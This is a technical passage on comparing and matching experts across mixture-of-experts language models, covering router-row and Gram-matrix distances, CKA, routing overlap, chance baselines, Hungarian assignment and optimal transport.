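The rescaled expert computes the same function as the original. The crossed expert does not, because its output columns have been swapped but its input rows have not. A reliable score would rate the rescaled expert as more similar to the original than the crossed expert is.

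### Router rows

The cheapest score uses only the router. Tran and colleagues subtract the average from each model's rows and biases and then measure the ordinary distance between expert $i$ of one model and expert $j$ of the other:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\lVert \hat r_i - \hat r'_j \rVert^2 + (\hat b_i - \hat b'_j)^2}, \qquad \hat r_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N} \sum_m r_m$$

Without the subtraction, a harmless shift can produce a wrong match. In the two-expert layer with router rows $(1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 1)$ for B, adding $(5, -3)$ to every row of a copy puts A's copy at $(6, -3)$ and B's copy at $(5, -2)$. A's original row is then 5.83 away from its own copy but only 4.47 away from B's. After centring, these distances are 0 and 1.41.

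Shifts of this kind seem to arise in ordinary training. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) trained two billion-parameter models from the same initial weights. They balanced one model's experts with an auxiliary loss and the other's with adjustable biases that send no gradient to the router. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine between two rows of the same router was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it.

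Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the load-balancing loss pulls the experts' directions together and leaves the softmax less to distinguish them by. But their cosines are between uncentred rows, so they include any component that all rows share, and that component doesn't affect the softmax. The load-balancing loss is also an unlikely source of a shared component. It depends on the scores through a softmax over all experts, so its gradients on the rows add up to zero for every token, and a plain gradient step can't move the average row. (AdamW can still move it, because it rescales each coordinate separately.) The run with the auxiliary loss also included a router z-loss, which penalises large scores and can push all rows in the same direction. Training with each loss alone would separate the two explanations. Whichever is right, centring the rows before comparing them removes the shared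 component.

Centring doesn't help if the trunks use different coordinates. No processing of the router's rows can reveal a change in the experts' networks, because swapping two networks without changing the router leaves every row unchanged.

### What a router row reveals about its expert

Router rows could still stand in for experts if training ties the two together. Ahrac and colleagues derive such a tie from the gradients. When a token with hidden state $h$ goes to expert $i$, the gradients for the expert's router row and for row $m$ of its gate matrix are both multiples of $h$:

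$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i \, h, \qquad \nabla_{g_{i,m}} L = \delta_{i,m} \, h$$

The same holds for the up matrix. Over many tokens, the router row and the expert's input weights thus become weighted sums of the same hidden states. The coefficients in these sums differ, though, and may have opposite signs, so the router row and input weights need not align. Ahrac and colleagues say that under AdamW the shared history is a reason to expect alignment but does not guarantee it.

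Their most relevant test is a control with shuffled pairings. They followed their bias-balanced model, which has 64 routed experts per layer, through six checkpoints up to step 40,000. At the last token of 1,024 titles, they correlated each selected expert's router score with the average activation of its gate neurons. They then shuffled the pairing of router rows and experts within each layer twenty times and averaged the resulting correlations. After initialisation, the correct pairs correlated more strongly than the shuffled ones. The correlation rose early in training and then partly declined.

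The shuffled control rules out the explanation that some hidden states are large and raise every score and every activation at once, because that effect would survive shuffling. A router row therefore contains information about its own expert in particular. However, the evidence comes from one small model without an auxiliary loss, and a correlation above the shuffled level doesn't mean that a row is enough to identify its expert among 64.

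Results for released models are more mixed. Ahrac and colleagues measured how strongly each expert's gate and up matrices respond to a token, using the lengths of $W^{\text{gate}} h$ and $W^{\text{up}} h$, and compared the selected experts with those the router did not select. The differences below are in standard deviations and are listed with the number of layers where the selected experts responded more strongly.

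| Model | Gate matrix | Up matrix |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 (16 of 16 layers) | +0.292 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | +0.166 (48 of 48) | −0.014 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 (22 of 40) | +0.281 (39 of 40) |

OLMoE is the only model in which both matrices follow the router's choice in every layer. To test whether OLMoE's experts use the router's direction, Ahrac and colleagues removed the part of each selected expert's input that lies along its router row, one layer at a time, without changing the routing. In 15 of the 16 layers, the loss rose by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing 32 control directions, which they constructed from the same expert's weights. Ranked by effect on the loss, the router's direction came first of the 33 in one layer and in the top five in 14. The router's direction therefore matters, but it is only one of an expert's many input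 directions.

A router row may mainly reflect which tokens its expert receives. Ahrac and colleagues also trained a model whose router has no learned weights. For each expert, the router keeps a running average of the hidden states sent to that expert, and it compares new tokens with these averages by cosine similarity. The training perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router. If averages can largely replace learned weights, the distance between two router rows is probably best treated as a low-compute estimate of whether two experts receive similar tokens. It doesn't measure whether the experts do similar things with those tokens.

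### Gram matrices

The other weight-based score from Tran and colleagues looks inside the experts. For experts with an input and an output matrix, and leaving out the biases, it is:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\lVert W_i^{\text{in}\top} W_i^{\text{in}} - W_j'^{\text{in}\top} W_j'^{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_i^{\text{out}} W_i^{\text{out}\top} - W_j'^{\text{out}} W_j'^{\text{out}\top} \rVert^2}$$

The products are Gram matrices. The first is the sum of each hidden unit's input row multiplied by itself, so the order of the units makes no difference. The second does the same for the output columns. Tran and colleagues therefore do not need to align units in all 4,096 possible pairs between two layers of 64 experts. They first choose 64 pairs, then align the units in those.

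The score ignores order, but it also loses the information about which input row belongs to which output column, because it sums the rows and columns separately. The original and the crossed expert compute different functions, but each has two Gram matrices equal to the identity, so the distance between the experts is zero. The rescaled expert has the Gram matrices $4I$ and $I/4$, which puts it at a distance of 4.37 from the original. The score therefore wrongly ranks the crossed expert as the closer match.

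Both faults have partial repairs. Before computing the matrices, one can rescale every unit so that its input row and output column have the same length. In a gated expert, these are the up row and the down column. Weight decay already pushes the two lengths towards each other during training, so this fault is probably milder in practice than in the example.

Adding the product $W^{\text{out}} W^{\text{in}}$ to the comparison distinguishes the crossed expert from the original, because the product depends on which input row is paired with which output column. The product is the same for the original and the rescaled expert but different for the crossed one. Even with this addition, two experts that compute different functions can match. An expert with input rows $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and output columns equal to its input rows, has the same Gram matrices and the same product as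 the original. But it turns the input $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the original returns $(1, 0)$. The comparison fails here because all these matrices are computed without the ReLU between the two layers.

Rotating the trunk also changes the distances between Gram matrices, so neither router rows nor Gram matrices are reliable for comparing experts across models with different coordinates. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, which used a shared transformer, the two worked about equally well for matching experts.

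### Outputs on the same inputs

One can avoid the ambiguities of the weights by running the experts. Given hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_M$ in shared coordinates, a simple score is the squared difference between the outputs, relative to their size:

$$\text{error}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert E_i(h_t) - E'_j(h_t) \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert E_i(h_t) \rVert^2}$$

Identical functions score 0, and unrelated outputs of equal size score about 2. The rescaled expert scores 0. The crossed one scores 0.4 on the input $(2, 1)$ but would score 0 on $(1, 1)$, so the inputs need some variety. The score also depends on the size of the outputs, so an expert whose outputs are always twice as large scores 1. The cosine between the outputs is an alternative that ignores size. Upcycled experts look more alike on either measure because they share an ancestor. Subtracting the dense network's output corrects for this,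 just as subtracting its weights does when comparing weights.

If the trunks use different coordinates, comparing outputs entry by entry makes no sense. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way round this. Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, take the measure from Kornblith and colleagues (2019) and use it to compare the feed-forward layers of dense models. To apply its linear form to experts, run the same tokens through both models, write each expert's outputs as a table with one row per token, and subtract the mean of every column. Calling the tables $Y$ and $Y'$:

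$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Y' \rVert^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert \; \lVert Y'^\top Y' \rVert}$$

CKA is 1 if the outputs agree up to a rotation or reflection and an overall scale factor. In effect, it compares which tokens produce similar outputs in each expert, so it works across different trunks. The crossed expert also scores 1, because swapping two coordinates is a reflection. Two experts with a CKA of 1 may therefore write to entirely different directions in the trunk.

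CKA allows for more differences between experts than it needs to. Two trunks can differ by one rotation for the whole model, but CKA allows a new rotation for every pair of experts. If an estimate of the single rotation is available, a stricter test is to apply it to one model and then compute the output error.

Small samples also inflate CKA. If two experts' outputs are unrelated and vary equally in all $d$ directions, the expected score is roughly $d/(d + M)$ for $M$ tokens. With 2,048 entries per output, that is 0.17 for 10,000 tokens and 0.91 for 200. Real outputs vary more in some directions than in others, which changes these numbers. It is therefore safer to measure the baseline by shuffling the tokens in one expert's table of outputs. Verma and colleagues used about 10,000 tokens or image patches and found blocks of layers with highly similar feed-forward outputs in all three of their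 models, but no such pattern for attention.

Comparing the activations of hidden units is an intermediate option between comparing weights and comparing outputs. To align two layers, Verma and colleagues choose the pairing of units whose activations have the highest total correlation. The average correlation of the paired units could also serve as a similarity score for two experts. This score doesn't depend on the trunk's coordinates or on the scale of a unit, but it ignores the weights that turn activations into the expert's output, so the crossed expert again scores a perfect 1. For gated experts, Verma and colleagues correlate the product of the gate and up branches. Flipping the signs of a unit's up row and down column leaves the expert's output unchanged but turns a correlation of 1 into −1. Taking the absolute value of each correlation avoids this.

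### Whose inputs

Any comparison of outputs depends on which tokens are used. Running every expert on every token is simple and treats both models alike, but an expert in a layer that selects 8 of 64 receives only an eighth of the tokens on average, and it was never trained on the rest in their current form. Suppose two experts agree perfectly on the eighth that they both receive and give unrelated outputs elsewhere. Their error over all tokens is 1.75, close to the value of about 2 for completely unrelated outputs, even though one could replace the other without affecting the model.

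Testing expert $j$ only on the tokens that expert $i$ receives measures how well $j$ could replace $i$. The result can differ when the two experts swap roles. For example, an expert for all punctuation might replace an expert for commas, while the comma expert fails on brackets. Reporting both results shows this difference, which a single average would hide.

One could also keep only the tokens that both experts receive, but these may be few. Two unrelated experts in such a layer would share about 156 of 10,000 tokens, and with 156 tokens the baseline for CKA in the example above is 0.93. Even the 1,250 tokens that a single expert receives give a baseline of 0.62.

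In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used the tokens an expert received to test how clearly its neurons represent a concept such as a part of speech. They also point out that a selected expert may contribute little, since it may output a vector close to zero. To find texts on which an expert is active, they therefore look at the update it adds to the trunk. This is also a reason to compare $w_i E_i(h)$, the output multiplied by its gate weight, rather than the bare output when measuring what the experts contribute to their models.

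### Counting shared tokens

Routing scores compare experts by which tokens they receive, without using anything inside the experts. Computing them requires running the same text through both models and recording which experts receive each token. If the models split text into different tokens, the records first have to be lined up by position in the text.

In the following made-up example, each of two models has three experts and selects one per token. Each cell shows how many of the 100 tokens went to a given expert in the first model and a given expert in the second.

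| | B's expert 1 | B's expert 2 | B's expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expert 1 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| A's expert 2 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| A's expert 3 | 0 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Comparing by number gives an overlap of 31%, the sum of the diagonal. For a score between individual experts, one can divide the tokens that both receive by the tokens that at least one of them receives, which is the Jaccard similarity:

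$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n'_j - n_{ij}}$$

A's expert 1 scores $5/65 = 0.08$ with B's expert 1 and $30/50 = 0.60$ with B's expert 2. If the two routers assigned tokens independently, with the same total for each expert, A's expert 1 and B's expert 2 would share 16 tokens and score 0.25, so 0.60 is well above chance.

Mutual information gives one number for the whole table. It measures how much knowing a token's expert in one model helps to predict its expert in the other:

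$$I = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i \, p'_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is a cell's share of the tokens, and $p_i$ and $p'_j$ are the shares of its row and column. The cell with 30 tokens contributes $0.30 \log_2 (0.30 / 0.16) = 0.27$ bits, and all cells together come to 0.67. Each router's choices have an entropy of 1.57 bits, so the normalised value is 0.43. Renumbering either model's experts doesn't change the mutual information, so it is useful before any matching to see whether two layers divide the tokens in similar ways, but it can't show which expert goes with which.

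Normalised mutual information (NMI) suits layers that select one expert per token. If a layer selects 8 of 64, one could count every pair made of one of a token's experts in the first model and one in the second, but then even identical routers would score badly. If experts have no preferred partners, the score is only about 0.04, because seven eighths of the pairs join different experts. Counting only each token's top expert avoids this. Sparse tables of counts inflate the score, so with 64 experts per model and 10,000 tokens, even independent routers would score about 0.05. Lee and colleagues also report an NMI for fine-tuned models, but they compare communities of experts and assume that the expert numbers correspond.

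Two experts can process the same tokens without doing the same thing with them. When a router selects several experts per token, experts that are often selected together share many tokens by design. For example, experts 23 and 48 in layer 7 of OLMoE often process the same connecting words. In a second model, the counterpart of expert 23 would also share many tokens with expert 48, so a Jaccard score could match it to expert 48 instead of expert 23.

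The lower-ranked selections are also less stable. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues removed the less important directions from the hidden states of several models and checked whether the router's ranking stayed the same. With 1,200 of 2,048 directions left, the top expert was unchanged for most tokens, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of them. Weighting each selection by its gate weight reduces the influence of these near-ties among lower-ranked experts.

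### Domain profiles

A coarser routing score compares where each expert's tokens come from. An expert's domain profile lists the shares of its tokens that come from, say, code, mathematics and news. The distance between two profiles $p$ and $q$ can be half the sum of the absolute differences, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Lee and colleagues use to compare how two routers spread their tokens over the experts:

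$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x p_x \log_2 \frac{p_x}{m_x} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x q_x \log_2 \frac{q_x}{m_x}, \qquad m_x = \frac{p_x + q_x}{2}$$

The distance between two profiles is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they have no domain in common. The two models can be given different texts, as long as the texts come from the same domains, and their tokenisers can differ.

Domain profiles are easy to collect but are a weak guide to function, because many experts can have the same one. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which they were most active. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, more than in whole subjects. An expert that closes brackets and one that opens them would have nearly the same domain profile.

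The kind of text matters too. Wang and colleagues found that, in its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The experts used for the two began to differ once the model started writing its answer to the question. Tested on prompts alone, most experts in those layers would seem not to specialize by domain.

### What chance alone produces

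Interpreting an overlap requires knowing how much unrelated routers would overlap by chance. If each router picks 8 of 64 experts at random, each expert in one set has an 8 in 64 chance of being in the other, so the average overlap is 12.5%. In the same layer, the Jaccard similarity of two experts' token sets has a lower chance level, about 6.7%, so the two measures need different baselines.

When some experts are busier than others, the chance level changes. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the first router selects expert $i$ for a token, and $q'_i$ the same for the second. If their choices are otherwise independent, then:

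$$\text{expected overlap} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i q_i \, q'_i$$

Suppose eight of the 64 experts take half of all selections. The overlap expected by chance is 28.6% if the same eight expert numbers are busy in both models, and 10.2% if eight different ones are busy in the second model. Two versions of one model usually have the same busy experts, so 12.5% understates their chance overlap. Using the measured shares in the formula gives a fairer baseline. Shuffling the tokens in one routing record gives the same baseline without the formula.

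### Sixty per cent overlap between "different models"

The meaning of an overlap figure can depend heavily on such details. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract an expert overlap of about 60% between different models answering the same question, no higher than for entirely different questions. This figure could easily be mistaken for a comparison of experts across mixtures.

Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 reasoning models had written for an existing benchmark. The solutions were to 30 problems from HMMT February 2025, a mathematics competition. The "different models" are the models that wrote these solutions. The overlaps are averages over three mixture-of-experts models. The measure compares sets of expert numbers, which only makes sense if both solutions pass through the same mixture. Expert 43 is therefore compared with itself on two texts, and the experiment didn't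 require matching experts between models.

For each solution, they ranked the experts of a layer by use and kept the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the selections. The overlap of two solutions is the Jaccard similarity of their sets:

| Two solutions with | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same question, different writers | About 60% |
| Different questions, same writer | About the same |
| Same question, same writer | Well above either |

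Within a mixture, changing the writer alters the use of experts about as much as changing the question does. This result helps show what routers respond to, but it isn't evidence for or against a correspondence between experts in separate mixtures.

Even within a mixture, 60% is hard to interpret alone, because the similarity expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. If two random sets each contain a fraction $f$ of a layer's experts, their Jaccard similarity is about $f/(2 - f)$. A perfectly even router needs 80% of its experts to cover 80% of the selections, which gives a chance level of 67%. If half of the experts are enough, the chance level is 33%. So 60% could be below chance or far above it. The contrast with solutions by the same writer to the same question doesn't have this problem, as long as the sets are of similar size in each comparison.

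### The measures side by side

Every measure misses some differences between experts, so agreement between two measures is stronger evidence when they miss different things. Centred router rows and domain profiles both mainly reflect which tokens an expert receives, so using both adds little over using one. Two experts are much less likely to share many tokens and also have a low output error on those tokens by chance.

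The last column gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations needed to compare all pairs of experts in one layer, excluding those used to run the models. The figures are for two models with 64 gated experts per layer, 2,048 entries in $h$, 1,024 hidden units per expert and 10,000 tokens.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Data it needs | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred router rows | A common shift of the rows; any change to the expert networks | Weights, with trunks in the same coordinates | 8 million |
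| Gram distance | Order of the hidden units; which input row belongs to which output column | Weights, with trunks in the same coordinates | 2 trillion |
| Output error | Order and rescaling of the hidden units; behaviour on untested inputs | Common hidden states in the same coordinates | 8 trillion |
| CKA | The same as output error; any rotation or overall rescaling of the outputs | The same text through both models, with many more tokens than entries in $h$ | 35 trillion |
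| Correlation of paired units | Order and positive rescaling of the units; rotation of the trunk; what the units write | The same text through both models | 50 trillion |
| Shared tokens (Jaccard) | Any change that leaves the routing alone | The same text through both models | Under 1 million |
| Mutual information | Any change that leaves the routing alone; the numbering of the experts | The same text through both models, with many tokens per pair of experts | Under 1 million |
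| Domain profile | Which tokens within a domain the expert receives; what it does with them | Texts sorted by domain, not necessarily the same ones | Under 1 million |

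## Turning similarity scores into a matching

A similarity table for two layers of 64 experts has 4,096 entries. Choosing the best partner for each expert separately can give two experts the same one. The usual remedy is to look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which is called the assignment problem. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of expert $i$ in model A with expert $j$ in model B, the goal is the order $\pi$ that attains

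$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

With distances instead of similarities, one minimises the total.

A table for three experts per model shows why this takes some care:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A program that always takes the highest remaining score pairs A1 with B1 (0.9), then A3 with B3 (0.4), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.3). The total is 1.6. The best assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05. Moving A1 to B2 lowers A1's score by 0.1, but it lets the program pair A2 with B1, which raises A2's score by 0.55.

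With 64 experts there are about $10^{89}$ possible orders, so trying them all is hopeless. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without doing so. It gives every row and every column a number, chosen so that the row number plus the column number is never less than the score where they cross. Because an assignment uses each row and column once, no assignment can total more than the sum of all these numbers. An assignment that reaches this bound must be optimal. In the example:

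1. Start with the highest score in each row (0.9, 0.85 and 0.4) as the row numbers, and zero for the columns. The bound is 2.15. Only A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B3 have scores equal to the sum of their numbers, and two of these pairs need B1.
2. Lower the numbers of A1 and A2, and raise that of B1, by the same amount until another pair reaches equality. This happens at 0.1, when A1's number is 0.8 and matches its score with B2. The bound is now 2.05.
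3. A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 all have equality and use each expert once. Their total is 2.05, so nothing can beat it.

The algorithm adds one pair at a time. Each addition takes at most about $N^2$ steps, so matching all $N$ experts takes at most about $N^3$ steps, or about 262,000 for 64 experts. Standard software includes fast versions. Verma and colleagues used a related algorithm from the SciPy library to align hidden units.

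### Experts first, then neurons

Tran and colleagues solve assignment problems at two levels. They first compute distances between experts and find the best pairing, once using centred router rows and once using Gram matrices, which gives two candidate orders. Then, within each matched pair, they score every hidden unit of one expert against every hidden unit of the other and solve for the best order of the units.

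In a deep network, the best order of the units in one layer depends on the order in the next. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *C²M³*, note that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Git Re-Basin, a popular method, treats one layer at a time in random order. They found that the accuracy of its merged models varied by up to 10% with that order. Mixture layers in a common trunk avoid this difficulty because each layer's expert order is independent of the others and an expert has only one layer of hidden units. A single assignment therefore gives the exact optimum for the chosen scores.

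For $N$ experts with $H$ hidden units each, the matching takes on the order of $N^3 + N H^3$ steps per layer. The table gives this number for a layer the size of OLMoE's and one the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

| | 64 experts, 1,024 units | 256 experts, 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|
| Match the experts ($N^3$) | 260 thousand | 17 million |
| Align the units in matched pairs ($N H^3$) | 69 billion | 2.2 trillion |
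| Align the units in all possible pairs ($N^2 H^3$) | 4.4 trillion | 560 trillion |

Matching the experts takes almost no time compared with aligning their units. At a billion steps per second, the two stages would take about 35 hours for DeepSeek-V3's 58 mixture layers, and less with several processors, since the pairs are independent. Aligning the units of every possible pair of experts would take about a year. These figures leave out constant factors and the work of filling the tables. For the units, filling the tables takes more multiplications than solving whenever the hidden state has more entries than an expert has units, as in both of these models, but graphics processors do it very quickly because it is ordinary matrix multiplication.

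Matching in two stages saves work, but the second stage can't correct a mistake in the first. Suppose A1's units detect commas and full stops, but the first stage wrongly matches it with an expert whose units detect verbs and nouns. The second stage will find the best order for those units, but reordering them won't make them detect punctuation. The right units are in another expert, behind another router row, and the procedure never moves units between experts. A wrong match also causes at least one more, because if A1 is matched with A2's correct partner, A2 must be matched with a wrong one.

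In experiments with four experts, Tran and colleagues tried all 24 expert orders and aligned the hidden units after each reordering. With a poor order, the interpolated model could do nearly as badly as with no alignment.

A compromise is to align the units for each expert's five best candidates, recompute the distances, and solve the expert assignment again. For DeepSeek-V3 this would take about a week on the same assumptions, and it would catch mistakes where the right partner ranked second or third in the first table.

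### Real matches and forced ones

An assignment always returns $N$ pairs, even from a table of random numbers. The overall level of an expert's scores doesn't affect which pairs it returns. If A3's scores in the example fell to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the best assignment would still pair A3 with B3. So a pair needs further evidence before it counts as a match.

One simple check is the margin, the score of a pair minus the best score that either expert has with anyone else. It has to be computed from both sides:

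| Pair | Score | Margin for A's expert | Margin for B's expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B2 | 0.80 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| A2–B1 | 0.85 | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| A3–B3 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Only A3 and B3 are each other's best partner, yet their score is the lowest of the three. They may be only weakly related but resemble the other experts even less. A1, by contrast, has two good candidates with similar scores. A small margin can therefore mean that an expert has several good partners rather than none, and the score helps distinguish the two cases.

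Statistical theory also suggests that similar experts are hard to identify individually. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) bound the error in recovering a mixture's experts from noisy data when the number of experts is known. If all four experts of a layer run on every input and no separate clusters are assumed, halving the smallest distance between two experts multiplies the bound by 64. If only two experts run at a time, the factor is 4, but this bound covers only the inputs on which the experts are active. These are upper bounds under idealised assumptions, so the real errors may grow more slowly.

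The scores of matched pairs also need to be compared with the scores the same procedure gives when there is no real correspondence between the experts. For scores based on tokens or outputs, one can shuffle the tokens in one model's record, recompute the table, solve the assignment again, and note the scores of the resulting pairs. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high matched pairs score by chance. The average of the table is too low a baseline because matching favors high scores. The highest of 64 random scores lies about 2.3 standard deviations above their average, so matched pairs can score well above the average even when nothing real connects them.

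Shuffling is a lenient test because it destroys every connection between the two records. Two routers that receive similar hidden states will divide tokens in somewhat similar ways even if neither has learned much. A stricter test could match a trained layer with a layer whose router has random weights, or with a layer at another depth. If pairs of experts score no higher than the pairs from this test, their scores show only that both layers respond to the same general features of text.

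#### Counting coincidences

Another test is to compare two matchings of the same experts. Two unrelated matchings of $N$ experts agree on one expert on average, whatever $N$ is. For 64 experts, the probability of three or more agreements is about 8%, and of five or more about 0.4%. Five or more agreements are therefore good evidence that the two matchings are related.

This kind of comparison can reveal common descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two dense models started from independent random weights. Ordinary initialisation and training treat all hidden units in a layer alike, so the same model with its units in a different order was equally likely to arise. One version of the test computes a similarity score for the original pair and for 99 copies with shuffled units. If the original pair scores higher than all the copies, the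 p-value is 0.01. A faster version matches units between the models by assignment and checks whether matched units have similar index numbers. On 21 models with the same architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of these models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after diverging from a related model.

The same reasoning applies to experts, as long as their router rows move with them. If an assignment between two 64-expert layers pairs five or more experts that have the same number in both layers, common descent is a much better explanation than chance. A negative result doesn't rule out resemblance, because two separate runs could learn identical experts in unrelated orders.

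To test for resemblance, one can compare the matchings that two different measures produce. Zhu and colleagues do something similar in their second test, matching hidden units once by the values from the gate matrix and once by those from the up matrix, then checking whether the two matchings agree. They trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data with different starting weights and data orders. At four checkpoints up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03, roughly what chance would produce.

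That is a surprisingly strong negative result. In a layer with 11,000 units, agreement on just 5% of them would put the correlation about five standard deviations above chance. Opposite signs in the up matrix could hide only about half of the true matches. So at this stage of training, very few individual units seem to have had a clear counterpart in the other model. We can infer little about experts from this, because they contain many units and could perform similar functions with different ones.

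Combining router rows and Gram matrices is reasonable for experts in a common trunk, because the two miss different things and the procedure of Tran and colleagues already computes a matching from each.

A similar check is to match the experts separately on each half of the text and count the pairs that occur in both. Pairs that occur in only one half are probably artefacts of a small sample. A forced pair can still occur in both, because A3 will be matched with B3 however much text is used. Splitting the text by subject instead of at random is a stricter test, because a pair that appears on both code and news is less likely to depend on one kind of text.

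### When one partner is the wrong number

If model A has 64 experts per layer and model B has 128, at least 64 of B's experts must remain unmatched. Rectangular assignment chooses the 64 pairs with the highest total similarity. An ordinary solver can do this if A is given 64 dummy experts that score zero with every expert in B.

Dummy experts are also useful when both models have the same number of experts, because they allow an expert to remain unmatched. Suppose we add three dummies to model B in the example and give each a score of 0.5 with every expert of A. The best assignment then pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with a dummy, for a total of 2.15. It never includes a pair that scores below 0.5, because replacing that pair with a dummy would raise the total. We can set this threshold from the shuffled baseline, for example at the score that only 5% of forced pairs exceed.

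Matching is harder when one expert's tokens are split among several experts in the other model. Suppose model A has one expert for all punctuation (40% of tokens) and one for words (60%), while model B has separate experts for commas (25%), brackets (15%) and words (60%). The Jaccard similarity of the punctuation expert is 0.63 with the comma expert and 0.38 with the bracket expert. A one-to-one matching keeps only the first of these pairs and leaves the bracket expert unmatched, although all its tokens go to the punctuation expert in model A. Dividing the number of shared tokens by the bracket expert's token count alone gives a score of 1, which reveals the split.

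Optimal transport makes such divided matches possible. It treats each expert as a quantity to distribute, such as its share $a_i$ or $b_j$ of the tokens, and looks for the best amounts $T_{ij}$ to send from expert $i$ to expert $j$:

$$\max_{T \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} S_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = a_i, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = b_j$$

In the example, the punctuation expert sends 25% to the comma expert and 15% to the bracket expert. When both versions have the same number of experts and every expert has an equal share, there is always a best solution that splits no expert, so the assignment problem is a special case of optimal transport. Tran and colleagues mention earlier work that used optimal transport to match individual neurons.

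The shares can also create false splits. If model B's shares came from text with more brackets, they might be 25%, 25% and 50%. Model A's word expert would then have to send 10% to one of the punctuation experts, however low the score, because the totals must agree. Partial transport relaxes this requirement so that some of the quantity can stay unmatched, much as dummies do in an assignment.

#### Surplus experts and Voronoi cells

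Statisticians face a similar problem when several fitted experts share the role of one true expert, because a one-to-one matching would treat all but one as errors. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2023), in *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts*, group them instead. Each fitted expert joins the Voronoi cell of the true expert whose parameters are closest to its own:

$$\mathcal{A}_j = \{\, i : \lVert \omega_i - \omega^*_j \rVert \leq \lVert \omega_i - \omega^*_\ell \rVert \ \text{for all } \ell \neq j \,\}$$

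Here $\omega_i$ contains the parameters of fitted expert $i$, including its router weights, and $\omega^*_j$ contains those of true expert $j$. A cell's size is the number of fitted experts that share one role. An illustration in *On Expert Estimation in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* (2024) has five fitted experts in three cells, so at least one cell contains more than one expert. For layers with shared experts, *On DeepSeekMoE* forms separate cells for shared and routed experts.

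Cell size matters because experts that share a cell take far more data to estimate. For two linear experts in one cell, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho find that halving the error in their router weights and constant terms takes about 256 times as much data, compared with four times for an expert alone in its cell. *Statistical Perspective of Top-K Sparse Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2023) finds the same pattern when the router selects only some of the experts.

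The combined weight of a cell is much easier to estimate than the individual experts in it. Halving the error in the combined weight takes only about four times the data, whatever the size of the cell. The way two fitted experts split one role can vary while the sum of their shares stays nearly the same. This suggests that groups of similar experts may have clear counterparts in another model even when the individual experts don't.

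When comparing two trained language models, neither model's experts are the true ones, so one has to choose which model defines the cells, and the choice changes the grouping. In the three-expert example, with similarity in place of distance, if model B defines the cells, A1 and A2 both join B1's cell and B2's is empty. If model A defines them, B1 and B2 both join A1's cell and A2's is empty. Together, these groupings suggest that A1 and A2 correspond as a group to B1 and B2. The assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which suggests a more precise correspondence than the scores support.

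Two experts can also correspond on only some inputs. In their results for sparse routing, Nguyen, Le and colleagues let the matching differ between regions of inputs where the router selects different sets of experts. In a language model, an expert for colons might match one expert in the other model on code and a different one on prose. Matching separately on each kind of text would reveal this, while a single table of scores computed on both would show a moderate score for each of the two experts.

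### Three or more runs

Matching more than two models pair by pair can lead to contradictions. Take models A, B and C with two experts each. In this example, the score depends only on whether the two experts have the same number:

| Models | Same number | Different numbers | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1–1, 2–2 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1–1, 2–2 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1–2, 2–1 |

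A1 matches B1, B1 matches C1, and C1 matches A2, so following the matches from A1 leads to A2 instead of back to A1. Each assignment is the best for its own table, but the three can't all describe the same correspondence.

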